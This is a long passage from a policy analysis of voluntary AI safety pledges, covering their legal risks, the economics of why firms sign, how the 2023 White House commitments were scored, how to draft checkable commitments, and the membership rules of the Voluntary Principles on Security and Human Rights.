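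A code of conduct often falls into that category. Hewlett-Packard promoted its ethics code after a spying scandal in 2006. In 2010 its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned after an inquiry into his relationship with a contractor found inaccurate expense reports. The share price fell, and a union pension fund sued. In *Retail Wholesale & Department Store Union Local 338 Retirement Fund v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, upheld the dismissal of the suit. The judges treated the code as a set of aspirations, not a factual claim that every executive obeyed it.

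Massey Energy, a coal company, made safety claims that investors could compare with its records. It reported an accident rate better than the industry average and described safety as a priority. In April 2010, an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Investors alleged that the published accident rates were false and that managers knew of serious violations. In *In re Massey Energy Co. Securities Litigation* (2012), a federal judge let the investors' claims go ahead, and the company's new owner later settled for $265 million. An AI company's report that it tested every model before release is closer to Massey's claims than a statement such as "we take safety seriously", which is closer to Hewlett-Packard's.

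An AI company takes on more legal risk when it files to sell shares to the public. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes it liable for a materially false statement in its registration statement, the document it files before the sale, even if it made an honest mistake. Buyers who sue normally do not have to show they read the document. A 1995 law protects many corporate forecasts and plans from private lawsuits, but it excludes initial public offerings. Fortune (2026) reported in June that several states had subpoenaed OpenAI over user safety as the company prepared for its first share sale.

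If a developer cites its safety pledges in such a filing as evidence of careful management but has already broken one, a court could find that account misleading. Warning investors that it "may" fail to keep its commitments might not protect it. The Ninth Circuit held in *In re Alphabet Securities Litigation* (2021) that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical when it has already materialised. Section 11 plaintiffs would still need to show a false statement in the filing, or an omission that made it misleading or breached a disclosure rule, so a broken summit pledge would not be enough by itself.

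### Contract claims by outsiders

People whom a pledge is meant to protect might try to enforce it as a contract. In *Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2009), employees of Wal-Mart's foreign suppliers, in countries including China, Bangladesh and Nicaragua, similarly tried to enforce Wal-Mart's supply contracts. The contracts included a code that required suppliers to obey local labour laws and allowed Wal-Mart to inspect their factories. The workers claimed to be third-party beneficiaries, meaning outsiders who can enforce a contract because the parties intended to benefit them.

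The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim. Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect but had not promised to do so, and the suppliers had made their promises to Wal-Mart. The court also rejected the workers' negligence claim, finding that Wal-Mart had no duty to protect them.

Someone harmed by an AI system would start from a weaker position than the Wal-Mart workers, who could at least cite a contract, because a summit pledge is not a contract.

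Companies can choose to create enforceable duties. After the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, clothing brands and trade unions signed a building-safety agreement with a binding arbitration clause. Two union federations brought cases against two brands under that clause, and both brands settled. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly to repair factories. Because the unions had signed the agreement, they did not need to argue that somebody else's contract protected them.

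### When rivals agree on common standards

Keeping a pledge can also create legal trouble if competitors use it to limit competition. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union both prohibit agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, although each leaves room for useful common standards. A promise by each AI company to publish its own safety framework is low-risk because the companies can still compete on safety, price and speed. A joint promise to delay new models for six months is riskier because it restricts what customers can buy.

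A pledge between competitors can break competition law even if its motive is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler over technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. The carmakers had assured one another that none would clean emissions better than the law required, even though they had the technology to do so. A pledge that sets a minimum and leaves every company free to exceed it avoids that particular problem.

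An official's encouragement does not by itself exempt companies from the Sherman Act. In 2019 four carmakers, including Ford and Honda, agreed with California to meet voluntary emissions targets stricter than those the federal government planned. The US Justice Department opened a competition investigation and closed it a few months later without bringing a case. Congress can create exemptions, and the Defense Production Act already offers a defence for certain voluntary agreements that the government has formally approved. Organisers who want rivals to coordinate on releases would need to look into such a defence before the signing.

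### Why companies may prefer vague promises

Deception law gives companies a reason to avoid the commitments that are most useful to monitors. A promise to publish test results within 30 days of a release is firm and verifiable enough for article 6(2)(b), and a false claim to have kept it could support a shareholder suit. A promise to "prioritise" safety creates much less legal risk. Nike's response to its settlement suggests that companies may also publish less about their conduct if each factual statement might become evidence.

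The incentive has limits. Vague wording in a pledge does not excuse a false claim elsewhere in a company's advertising, and it is no defence to an unfairness case. Precise duties also vary in risk, because a company can control whether it publishes a report by a certain date much more easily than whether its model ever causes harm.

Organisers who want consumer law to support a pledge could ask signatories to state on their product pages that they follow it, much as Safe Harbor required a public declaration. This would help satisfy the advertising condition in the EU directive and give the FTC a statement made to customers. It would also give lawyers at cautious companies a reason to advise against signing.

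## Why companies sign and why some decline

A company that signs a pledge takes on some legal risk and receives no payment. Researchers have suggested three reasons companies sign anyway: to improve their own reputation, to share in the good reputation of a group, and to make a binding law less likely. Most of this research concerns pollution, where governments have used voluntary agreements for much longer than in AI or online safety.

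### Reputation

Customers, employees and investors often cannot see how carefully a company behaves, so a public promise may reassure them. Economists call such a promise a signal. It is informative only if it is harder for careless companies to make than for careful ones.

Suppose signing brings any AI developer goodwill worth 20. A developer that already tests its models thoroughly might spend 5 to keep the promise, while one that has never tested them would have to spend 50. If outsiders will discover broken promises, only the careful developer signs. If nobody checks, both sign, because the other developer can skip the testing, and customers can't use the list of signatories to tell which developer is careful.

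Many pledges are almost unchecked. Joining the UN Global Compact takes a few clicks on an application page. An organisation that fails to deliver on a pledge suffers only in reputation, as Durkee points out, and only if somebody notices the failure.

A government's name may make a company's claims more believable. In *The Use of Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policymaking in the U.S*, Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2004) say a company with a good environmental record may join a voluntary programme instead of simply advertising its record because the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs many of these programmes, is neutral and may check some of the claims. A government that only hosts a signing ceremony lends its name but does not check what companies say.

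If companies sign for the sake of reputation, those that already behave well and whose customers care about it should sign first. It is unclear how many customers do care. A Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2019) cites evidence that consumers look at price and give little thought to corporate responsibility. Staff and investors may be a better audience, particularly for AI companies that compete for a small number of researchers.

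### A shared good name

The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash treat voluntary programmes as clubs whose members share a brand. One member's use of the brand leaves no less for the others, and companies outside the club cannot use it. This gives companies a reason to join but also to cheat, since a member that skips its duties still benefits from the club's reputation until outsiders find out. A scandal at one member then lowers the value of membership for all.

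Clubs therefore need rules and a way to catch members who shirk. For Potoski and Prakash, a strong club has outside audits, publication of the results, and penalties. They count ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, as a weaker club because it requires outside audits but does not require companies to publish the findings.

Strict rules also deter companies that would find compliance expensive, and if few companies join, the club's brand may be too obscure to be worth having. Loose rules attract more members, but some of them want to use membership to hide poor conduct, and careful companies then gain little by staying.

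A club can also be weak because its members choose their own targets. Brouhle and colleagues report that Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own programme, has been criticised for letting members set goals they would have met anyway. The Seoul commitments have a similar weakness, since each AI company sets its own risk thresholds. The Paris Call hardly qualifies as a club, because anyone can endorse it and so membership does not distinguish its members from others.

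Club theory predicts that a strict scheme will attract companies that can meet its standard fairly cheaply and whose buyers cannot judge their conduct directly. A private security company bidding for an embassy contract fits this description well. A famous AI developer fits it less well, because the public already has an opinion of it and it may gain little from a label it shares with smaller rivals.

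### Avoiding a law

Companies may also sign to make a binding law less likely, which is known as regulatory preemption. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), quotes a technical director at the American home appliance makers' association, who believed that "the only way to avoid government regulation is to move faster than the government". The paper also mentions six Wall Street firms that tightened their controls on derivatives trading in 1995 to head off legal restrictions.

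Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled this as a bargain between a regulator and a polluter. If they fail to agree, the legislature may or may not pass a law. In the simplest version, a company accepts a voluntary agreement if

cost of the agreement ≤ probability of a law × cost of complying with the law.

If a company sees a 40% chance of a law that would cost it 100, refusing to sign has an expected cost of 40. It will therefore sign only if the pledge costs 40 or less.

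A pledge may achieve more than the government could expect from trying to legislate. SRCC's *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, a set of lecture slides that follows Charles Kolstad's textbook on environmental economics, assumes that companies can do the same work more cheaply if they choose the method themselves. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a law requiring 50 safety tests at a cost of 2 each, and a company could run its own tests for 1 each. The law's expected cost to the company is 40, so the company would agree to as many as 40 tests. The government can expect an average of 20 tests from trying to legislate, so any number between 20 and 40 leaves both sides better off, provided the company keeps its promise.

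Segerson (1998), in *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Approaches to Food Safety*, adds goodwill, subsidies and the cost of accidents to the calculation. A company takes voluntary measures if

*Bᵥ + S − Cᵥ − qL ≥ r(Bₘ − Cₘ − qL) + (1 − r)(B₀ − pL)*.

The left side is the company's expected payoff from acting voluntarily. It equals the benefits *Bᵥ*, which include sales and goodwill, plus any subsidy *S*, minus the cost *Cᵥ* and the expected loss from an accident, which has probability *q* and costs the company *L*. The right side is the company's expected payoff from waiting. With probability *r* the government imposes the measures, which bring benefits *Bₘ* and cost *Cₘ*. Otherwise the company takes no precautions, earns *B₀* and faces a higher accident probability, *p*.

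Goodwill raises the amount a company will spend. In the example below, the law would again cost 100, signing brings goodwill worth 15, and accidents and subsidies stay at zero.

| Chance of a law | Most a company will spend without goodwill | Most it will spend with goodwill |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 15 |
| 10% | 10 | 25 |
| 40% | 40 | 55 |
| 100% | 100 | 115 |

If a law is certain to pass, a company does better to act voluntarily as long as doing so costs no more than complying with the law and earns at least as much goodwill. If there is no threat of a law, a company acts only if the extra sales, goodwill and avoided accident losses cover the cost.

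The threat of a law can also fade after a company signs. Suppose a company accepts a pledge that costs 30 a year when there is a 40% chance that year of a law that would cost it 100, and an election then cuts the chance to 10%. Keeping the promise still costs 30 a year, while abandoning it has an expected cost of only 10. Because the pledge is not binding, the company will be tempted to drop it or quietly do less, unless it expects to lose at least 20 in reputation. A designer who expects political support for a law to weaken would do well to ask for costly steps early, such as building a testing team, and arrange monitoring that does not depend on the same politicians.

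Companies can also weaken the threat of a law. Segerson and Miceli treat the probability of a law as fixed, but Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate*, let the regulator raise it by working to persuade legislators. If a company has already done part of the work, the regulator has less to gain from a law and makes less effort. Suppose the company in the original example first takes steps that cost 10. If the chance of a law stayed at 40%, the most it would then accept, including those steps, would be 46 (40% of 100 plus 60% of 10). If the chance fell below a third, the figure would drop below 40, the most it would accept if it had done nothing, and its bargaining position would be stronger.

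### Evidence on preemption

Maxwell and colleagues looked for evidence that companies do more when a law is more likely. In their model, people who want a law have to spend money to organise and lobby, and companies do just enough voluntarily to make lobbying not worth the expense. If organising is very expensive, companies do not need to do anything. If it is very cheap, they may abandon voluntary action, because satisfying the public would cost more than fighting the law.

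The economists studied 17 toxic chemicals that American manufacturers released between 1987 and 1992. Releases fell by 40%, although no regulation limited them. The economists measured the threat in each state by the share of residents who belonged to the Sierra Club or the Natural Resources Defense Council, two environmental groups. States with more members had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped, after allowing for income, population and the size of the industries involved. Pollution may affect who joins such groups or where their members live, so they first estimated membership from other facts about each state, such as education and voting.

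These results fit the preemption theory but do not rule out other explanations. A state with many environmentalists also has more customers and neighbours who can embarrass a polluter, so concern for reputation could produce the same pattern. Education and voting might also be connected with pollution in other ways, for instance through the kinds of factory a state attracts. A federal law had recently forced companies to publish their pollution releases, which made both lobbying and public shaming easier.

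In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether companies' voluntary environmental programmes reduce demand for a law. They ran experiments with three groups that can press for environmental rules: voters, government officials, and activists reached with help from the conservation group Audubon. The voter study covered six environmental issues, according to *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

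For companies, this means a pledge that costs them little may be enough to prevent a law that would cost them much more, provided their rivals join. A government official who persuades the last reluctant company to sign may also weaken support for the government's own bill. But the experiments measured attitudes, whereas in a real dispute campaigners would attack a weak pledge, and legislators would hear from them as well as from the companies.

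Economists disagree about whether preemption harms the public. Maxwell and colleagues argue that, under certain conditions, people who could lobby for a law but choose not to must be at least as well off with the voluntary measures. Fleckinger and Glachant find that early action by a company leaves society worse off if the regulator then settles for a voluntary agreement, because the company has weakened the threat the regulator bargains with. Egorov and Harstad (2017) find in *Private Politics and Public Regulation* that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays.

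The more favourable result in the model by Maxwell and colleagues assumes that companies cannot reverse their voluntary measures, as when a manufacturer builds cleaner equipment into its factory. Few technology pledges satisfy this assumption. A promise to test future AI models is much easier to abandon, so the public could give up its chance of a law and later lose the voluntary measures as well.

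### Pledges that fill a gap or lead to a law

Preemption is a weak explanation for pledges on subjects where no law was likely. More than a third of the American programmes that Brouhle and colleagues listed in 2004 dealt with global warming, where the government had limited legal authority and lacked the political will for strict limits. Defenders of such programmes can reasonably say that the alternative was no action. But the bargaining model suggests that companies will promise little without the threat of a law, unless goodwill or subsidies make up for its absence.

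A pledge can also increase support for a law. Companies that have already paid for precautions may want their competitors to pay too. DuPont, then the largest maker of CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, publicly supported international limits in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs. It was better placed than many rivals to sell substitutes.

A missed pledge can also lead to binding law if it included a number. In 1998 European carmakers promised the European Commission that their new cars would emit an average of no more than 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. They missed the target, and the European Union adopted binding limits in 2009. Critics can argue that the pledge delayed those limits by about a decade, though supporters can reply that the missed target gave legislators clear evidence that voluntary action had not been enough.

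### Why governments want the signatures

A signed pledge gives a government a quick announcement and a definite promise, without the effort and uncertainty of getting a bill through the legislature. Companies also know more than officials do about what their systems can do and what each precaution would cost. When they accept a specific target, they reveal something about what is feasible, which makes it harder for them to argue later that the same target would be impossible to meet if it were made law.

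How much a government can ask of companies depends partly on its power to legislate. Brouhle and colleagues explain that Congress largely keeps American regulatory agencies out of lawmaking, so the agencies cannot credibly threaten companies with new rules. They have mostly offered publicity and technical help instead. In Europe, regulators more often negotiate agreements with a whole industry while legislation remains a possibility. By this reasoning, an AI safety institute with no power to make rules should expect weaker promises than a ministry with a bill ready to introduce.

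### Why companies refuse

Legal exposure is one reason companies decline to sign. In July 2025 Meta declined to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary text that helps companies show they comply with the AI Act. Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the Act required.

Another reason is that the same pledge can require much more of one company than of another. A developer that already employs a large testing team can keep a promise to test with little extra spending, while a smaller rival may have to hire a team. A company that lets anyone download its models cannot recall the copies, so a promise to withdraw a model found to be dangerous would force it to change how it does business.

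Companies may also distrust their rivals. In *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, Dawson and Segerson (2000) studied an industry that will face a tax unless it meets a joint pollution target. If enough companies take part, those that stay out avoid the tax without paying for the reductions. Dawson and Segerson show that some companies will join anyway.

Suppose a government will tax ten identical companies unless they meet a target voluntarily. The tax would cost each company 60, and meeting the target would cost 300 between them. If all ten take part, each pays 30, but any one could leave and let the other nine cover its share. Companies keep leaving until five remain, each paying 60. If one more left, the other four would have to pay 75 each and would prefer the tax, so the five stay. The five that left pay nothing and avoid the tax, so they do better than the five that signed, even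 though all ten are equally careful.

A company that refuses to sign a pledge can gain an advantage over competitors that sign. Organisers can reduce this problem by making the pledge take effect only when a set number of competitors have joined, just as many treaties require a set number of ratifications. They could also threaten to regulate only the companies that stay out, which would remove the advantage of refusing.

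Distrust of the sponsor is harder to overcome. Brouhle and colleagues note that companies may be uncomfortable with a government that uses information they supply to steer their investment towards particular technologies. A company may also fear having to comply with the pledge and then with a law that the pledge was supposed to make unnecessary. A minister can promise not to introduce a bill but cannot usually bind the legislature or a successor. In the United States, a federal official also cannot promise that the states will not legislate.

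## Writing commitments that can be checked

A company willing to sign a pledge will usually still want loose wording, and an organiser keen to announce its name may agree. Loose wording makes it harder to work out later whether the company kept its promise. The Biden administration's voluntary AI commitments are a good case for studying this problem because four researchers have tried to score every signatory on every promise in the text.

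### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In July 2024 the White House announced that Apple had joined, bringing the total to 16.

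The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight commitments. The companies promised to:

1. have their own staff and outsiders probe new models for dangerous abilities and other harms ("red-teaming");
2. work towards sharing information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. invest in protecting unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model;
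4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or similar ways for users to tell whether AI made a picture, video or recording;
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and how people should and should not use them;
7. prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. develop and deploy AI to help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

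Several of the eight commitments don't specify what would count as fulfilling them. "Work toward", "invest in" and "prioritize" describe effort, and a company can claim to have made an effort after doing very little. None of the eight has a deadline. The watermarking commitment covers only systems that a company introduces after it has developed its watermark, so a company that never finishes the watermark never has to apply it.

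The scope changed between the first two rounds. Where the July commitments mention particular models, they apply only to models more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. "Current" could mean the day of signing, which would cover every later model stronger than GPT-4, or the day of release, which would exclude a new model that was only the second best in the world. Many of the September signatories might never have released a model that qualified.

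The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), therefore compares each new model with the same company's most advanced one. This brought in companies far behind the leaders, but it still leaves out new models that are cheaper or smaller than the company's best. The September version also added qualifiers. For instance, companies need to test for the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and they decide what is relevant. The text does not state whether it replaced the July version for the first seven signatories.

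Under both versions, the companies "intend" the commitments to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" come into force. The text does not specify whose regulations count, who decides whether the issues are the same, or whether a law on one subject ends all eight promises. A company could argue that California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, had released it from its promise to red-team. A critic could reply that the drafters meant federal rules, and that a law on severe risks does not cover watermarks in any case.

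Uncertainty about when the 2023 commitments end has already caused confusion. *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (People of Color in Tech, 2025) reports a finding by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that Anthropic took the commitments off its website in March 2025. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, said it still intended to honour them. If the commitments had named the law that would end them, or set a fixed end date, it would have been clear whether they still applied without a statement from a founder.

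### Scoring the signatories

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text. They applied these to 16 companies, making 480 judgments in all. They accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, and where an indicator concerned a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship model.

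Two of the researchers independently judged all 480 pairs, deciding for each whether a company had shown that it kept a particular part of the pledge. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. The vague wording of the commitments was one of the main causes of disagreement.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% (25 of the 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

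| Commitment | Number of tests | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% (23% on another count) |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Watermarking | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Help with society's problems | 3 | 35% |

The two figures for weight security come from a disagreement within the study over how to score Palantir, which as far as the researchers knew did not develop frontier models. If Palantir scores zero, 11 companies have zero and the average is 17%. If it gets full marks because it has no such weights to protect, the average is 23% and Palantir's overall score rises from 37% to 47%. The same problem affects more companies' scores for watermarking. Fourteen companies got full marks, many because they made no audio or pictures.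 The eight that did averaged 84%.

Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, against 41% for everyone else. These comparisons are almost the same, because the July group consisted of the Forum's six members and Inflection, which scored 37%, below the September average. Knowing that a company signed early therefore adds little once we know whether it belonged to the Forum.

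The scoring also slightly favoured members of the Forum, because membership was usually enough to pass two of the tests on sharing information. Those two tests were worth about 7 percentage points, which explains only a small part of the gap.

### What the scores cannot show

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only the sixth commitment is mainly about publishing, so a company could have kept several of the others in private and scored nothing. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for them, because it had not shown that they covered the required kinds of risk. Companies have a good reason not to discuss weight security, since a detailed account of the defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this but note that at least one company disclosed something on each of the three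 security tests.

The scoring can also be generous, because the researchers gave credit for helpful steps even if the company's other actions worked against them. For example, Meta earned a point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

Some of the low scores depend on how the researchers read the text. The fourth commitment lets a company either set up a new reward scheme or add its AI systems to an existing one. The researchers scored these as two separate tests, so Adobe got 50% even though it had kept the commitment as written by extending its existing scheme to its image generator. If either option were enough, the average for this commitment would rise from 34% to 50%.

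Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for this promise, but in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signing, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said that OpenAI's scheme failed the commitment because it excluded problems with the company's models. He also thought that Google, Microsoft and Meta technically complied with schemes that left out jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards), which the promise's loose wording allowed.

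The choice of model also affects the scores. Microsoft's score is based partly on Phi-4, a deliberately small model that was arguably outside the scope of the July commitments.

The scores also cannot separate what companies did because of the pledge from what they would have done anyway. The study has no earlier score for comparison, and some of its evidence is older than the pledge. Salesforce's point for protecting children cites a page from 2019, and two of Meta's points cite work from 2022. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, an article on the first round, suggested that the companies might already be following most of what they had promised. The high scorers may have been the companies that already had the most safety work to report. The study is still good evidence of how little the public could verify, and its recommendations are most convincing on that point.

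### Choices for the drafter

The 2023 text assigns every promise to "companies", which works badly because their businesses differ. Scale AI tests other developers' models as a service, but it failed the internal red-teaming criterion because it had described no such testing of its own. Microsoft builds its own models and also sells access to OpenAI's, and the text does not specify which company must test a model they both sell. A drafter can avoid this by explicitly assigning the duty to whoever trains the model or to whoever offers it to the public.

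Outsiders can check a commitment to do something that leaves evidence, such as paying a reward, delaying a release or publishing a safety framework (as the Seoul companies promised to do). A commitment to "advancing privacy" is harder to check because keeping it need not produce any particular evidence.

Deadlines work best if they run from an event that the company cannot quietly postpone. A release date is a good choice because a company cannot plausibly deny releasing a model that it is selling. Regular intervals also work. Anthropic states on its tracking page, updated in July 2026, that it publishes reports on the risks of its systems every three to six months, which anyone can check by comparing publication dates. The company also describes the reports there as "subject to review by independent external parties", which is harder to check because it leaves open whether a reviewer examines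 every report.

The text should also specify what evidence will be enough to show that a commitment has been met. Wang and colleagues recommend this and suggest putting the details in an appendix if the main text has to stay readable. Where the evidence is sensitive, as with the security of model weights, an auditor could inspect it in private and publish only whether the company passed. The public would have to trust the auditor, but that is better than relying on the company's word or publishing details that might help thieves.

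Someone has to publish the results, and the researchers propose that each company report what it has done about each commitment, for example six months after signing. They also want each company to state what it changed because it signed, which their own scores don't measure. They praise an earlier version of Anthropic's page for matching the company's actions to its promises. But a company can edit its own website, so the host government should keep copies of all the reports in one place.

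The hardest of these choices is whether to use one text for every signatory. The September version acknowledges that companies' responsibilities depend on their roles, but doesn't assign any. Wang and colleagues propose separate commitments for each company or for each role in the supply chain. The White House did something similar in its 2024 commitments against image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties. Separate texts take longer to negotiate, and each company will compare its list with its rivals'. One compromise is a short common text on reporting, plus sections that apply only to companies that train models, sell access to them or run platforms.

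### Rewriting one promise

In the seventh commitment, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who look for misuse and other harms and try to prevent them. The researchers counted the commitment as met if a company identified such a team and showed that the team had enough resources and authority. Only Google and Inflection passed. OpenAI failed partly because it had set up a "Safety and Security Committee" and did not mention a trust and safety team. Because the commitment does not define such a team, a company's result can depend heavily on the name it uses.

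A version that an outsider could check might read:

> Each signatory that trains a generative AI model and offers it to the public will name one person to lead its trust and safety work. At least ten working days before it releases a model under a new name or version number, it will give that person the results of its safety tests. It will release the model only after that person approves the release in writing or the chief executive overrules them in writing. Within 30 days of the release, it will publish the dates of these steps and state who made the final decision. Once a year, an independent auditor will compare the published dates and decisions with the company's records and publish the result.

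This wording replaces "empowering" with the specific power to stop a release unless the chief executive takes public responsibility for overruling the decision. It covers only companies that train models, so a company like Palantir would need a different clause and could not earn credit by default.

The new version costs the signatory much more. A developer that releases four models a year would lose up to 40 working days of sales if it had no other work to do on each model during the ten days, while a rival that has not signed would lose none. In practice, the developer could use much of that time to prepare its launches. The rule would still prohibit some existing practices. According to a Washington Post report that Transformer cites, OpenAI rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in a week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. It is hard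 to call that a breach under the 2023 wording.

The chief executive also gives up some privacy, because if a model later causes harm, journalists and lawyers will know whether the head of safety objected. A false notice could also expose the company to a deception claim. The auditor's fee is probably the smallest of these burdens for a large developer, but it might matter to a start-up with 30 employees, which might also have nobody suitable to lead the work.

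However, a company could meet the rewritten commitment without serving its purpose. It could appoint someone who approves everything and still pass the audit every year, or avoid the review by updating a model without changing its name or version number. Both tricks would violate the spirit of the original promise, but that promise was too vague for anyone to prove a breach. Adding rules against each trick would make the text longer and harder to negotiate.

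If companies resist, the organiser can shorten the ten-day wait or exempt the smallest developers and still have a promise that outsiders can check. Giving up the written decision or its publication would be a much bigger concession, because nobody outside the company could then tell whether the head of safety had any power.

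## Setting rules for joining, discipline and leaving

A well-drafted commitment lets outsiders find out when a company has broken it, but someone then has to respond. The organisers of a non-binding pledge cannot fine a company, and their strongest penalty is usually to remove it from the list of signatories. Removal matters only if being on the list is valuable, which depends on who is admitted and whether a company facing removal can resign first.

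Members of the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights, a pledge on guards, police and soldiers at mines and oil installations, have had more than 25 years to work on rules for joining, discipline and leaving. Under the pledge, a company should, for example, consider whether the soldiers protecting its mine have a record of abuse, and report credible new allegations to the host government. Member governments, companies and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) now meet and vote through the Voluntary Principles Initiative. Under the Initiative's *Governance Rules* (2024), members can expel one another even though the principles create no legal obligations.

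### How applicants get in

In 2006 the members opened the scheme to more companies and to the governments of countries where the mines and oilfields are. CSRwire (2006) reported that each newcomer needed the consensus of the existing participants. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Security, human rights and business*, companies such as Petrobras and Sinopec could join even if their home governments did not. The NGOs in the scheme responded with a joint statement of "deep disappointment" because the members had still not settled what participation involved. The members adopted formal participation criteria a year later.

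According to the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Categories of Membership*, companies can now apply if they extract or develop natural resources, which includes renewable energy and large-scale agriculture. Every successful applicant starts as an "engaged" member, who can attend meetings but not vote. The initiative's *New Process for the Admission of Companies into the VPI* (2025) made entry harder by requiring companies to summarize the security and human rights risks at their high-risk operations and show that they have already put effort and money into the principles, for instance by training staff.

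An engaged company then has two to five years to seek full membership. Under the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Engaged Corporate Membership Process* (2026), it presents its practices to the other members in a session of up to two hours, where two of them question it. The secretariat turns members' recommendations into a plan, usually with deadlines of nine to twelve months, and checks progress after six months. The company reports back in writing and by videoconference before the Board votes on full membership.

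Governments, companies and NGOs each have four of the twelve votes on the Board, which the 2024 rules call the Steering Committee. If its members cannot reach consensus, those rules require eight votes in favour, including at least two from each group. Three NGO votes against a mining company can therefore keep it out even if every government and company votes to admit it, and three company votes can likewise keep out an NGO.

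The entry rules for NGOs are mostly about money. Many NGOs train guards or advise mining companies, so they may depend on the members they are supposed to criticise. Under the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Framework for Admission of New NGOs* (2025), applicants must name their main funders, and the Board can reject a group that hopes to win contracts or raise funds from other members. New NGOs can ask for full membership after a year. Full NGO members must disclose all income from other members and may not vote on any member with which they have a relevant financial tie.

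The Voluntary Principles Initiative (2019) told applicants that a government has to write and carry out an action plan. Governments can be slow to produce these plans. Mozambique became an engaged member in May 2024, and in December 2025 it was still reaffirming its commitment to develop one, according to the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Activities Report 2025/26* (2026).

Selective entry has kept the scheme small. The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *How we are governed and operate* listed 33 companies and 10 governments in October 2026, including four companies and one government that were still engaged members. The companies include BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil, Shell, Glencore and Rio Tinto, so it still covers a large share of the world's best-known oil and mining firms.

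### Reports and peer review

The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Membership Obligations (formerly Participation Criteria)* (2026) requires full members to send the secretariat a report by 30 April each year. Each company chooses its own indicators, which makes companies hard to compare. One might count the guards it has trained and another the complaints it has resolved. The 2024 rules expressly stated that the reports were not meant to grade participants against each other.

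Under those rules, the public saw a company's report only if the company chose to release it. The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Corporate Pillar Accountability (formerly Verification) Framework* (2026) instead has the initiative publish each report unless the company marks it confidential. The initiative encourages companies that keep a report confidential to provide a public version, but does not require one. An outsider who finds no report therefore cannot tell whether the company failed to write it or kept it private.

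Members also have to explain themselves in person. They agreed in 2015 to give "verification" presentations, made these compulsory for full members in 2019, and renamed them "implementation reviews" in 2024. The new name is more accurate, because the reviewers question a speaker but do not inspect sites. Under the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Implementation Review (formerly Verification) Framework* (2026), the member talks for 15 to 20 minutes, often about a site or policy it chooses. Two other members respond, at least one from a different group, and then anyone present can ask questions.

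Engaged companies present first. Members that have had a serious human rights incident come next, but only if the Board or the member asks for a presentation on it. A company whose guards have shot protesters therefore does not automatically have to account for the shooting. Nobody records the sessions, and the secretariat gives its brief summaries only to members.

### Complaints, inactive status and expulsion

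FIDH, an international federation of human rights groups, describes an older complaints procedure in *The Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights*. The procedure left members to settle disputes between themselves before taking them to the Plenary, the meeting of all full members. Expulsion required consensus, so one ally could protect an accused company.

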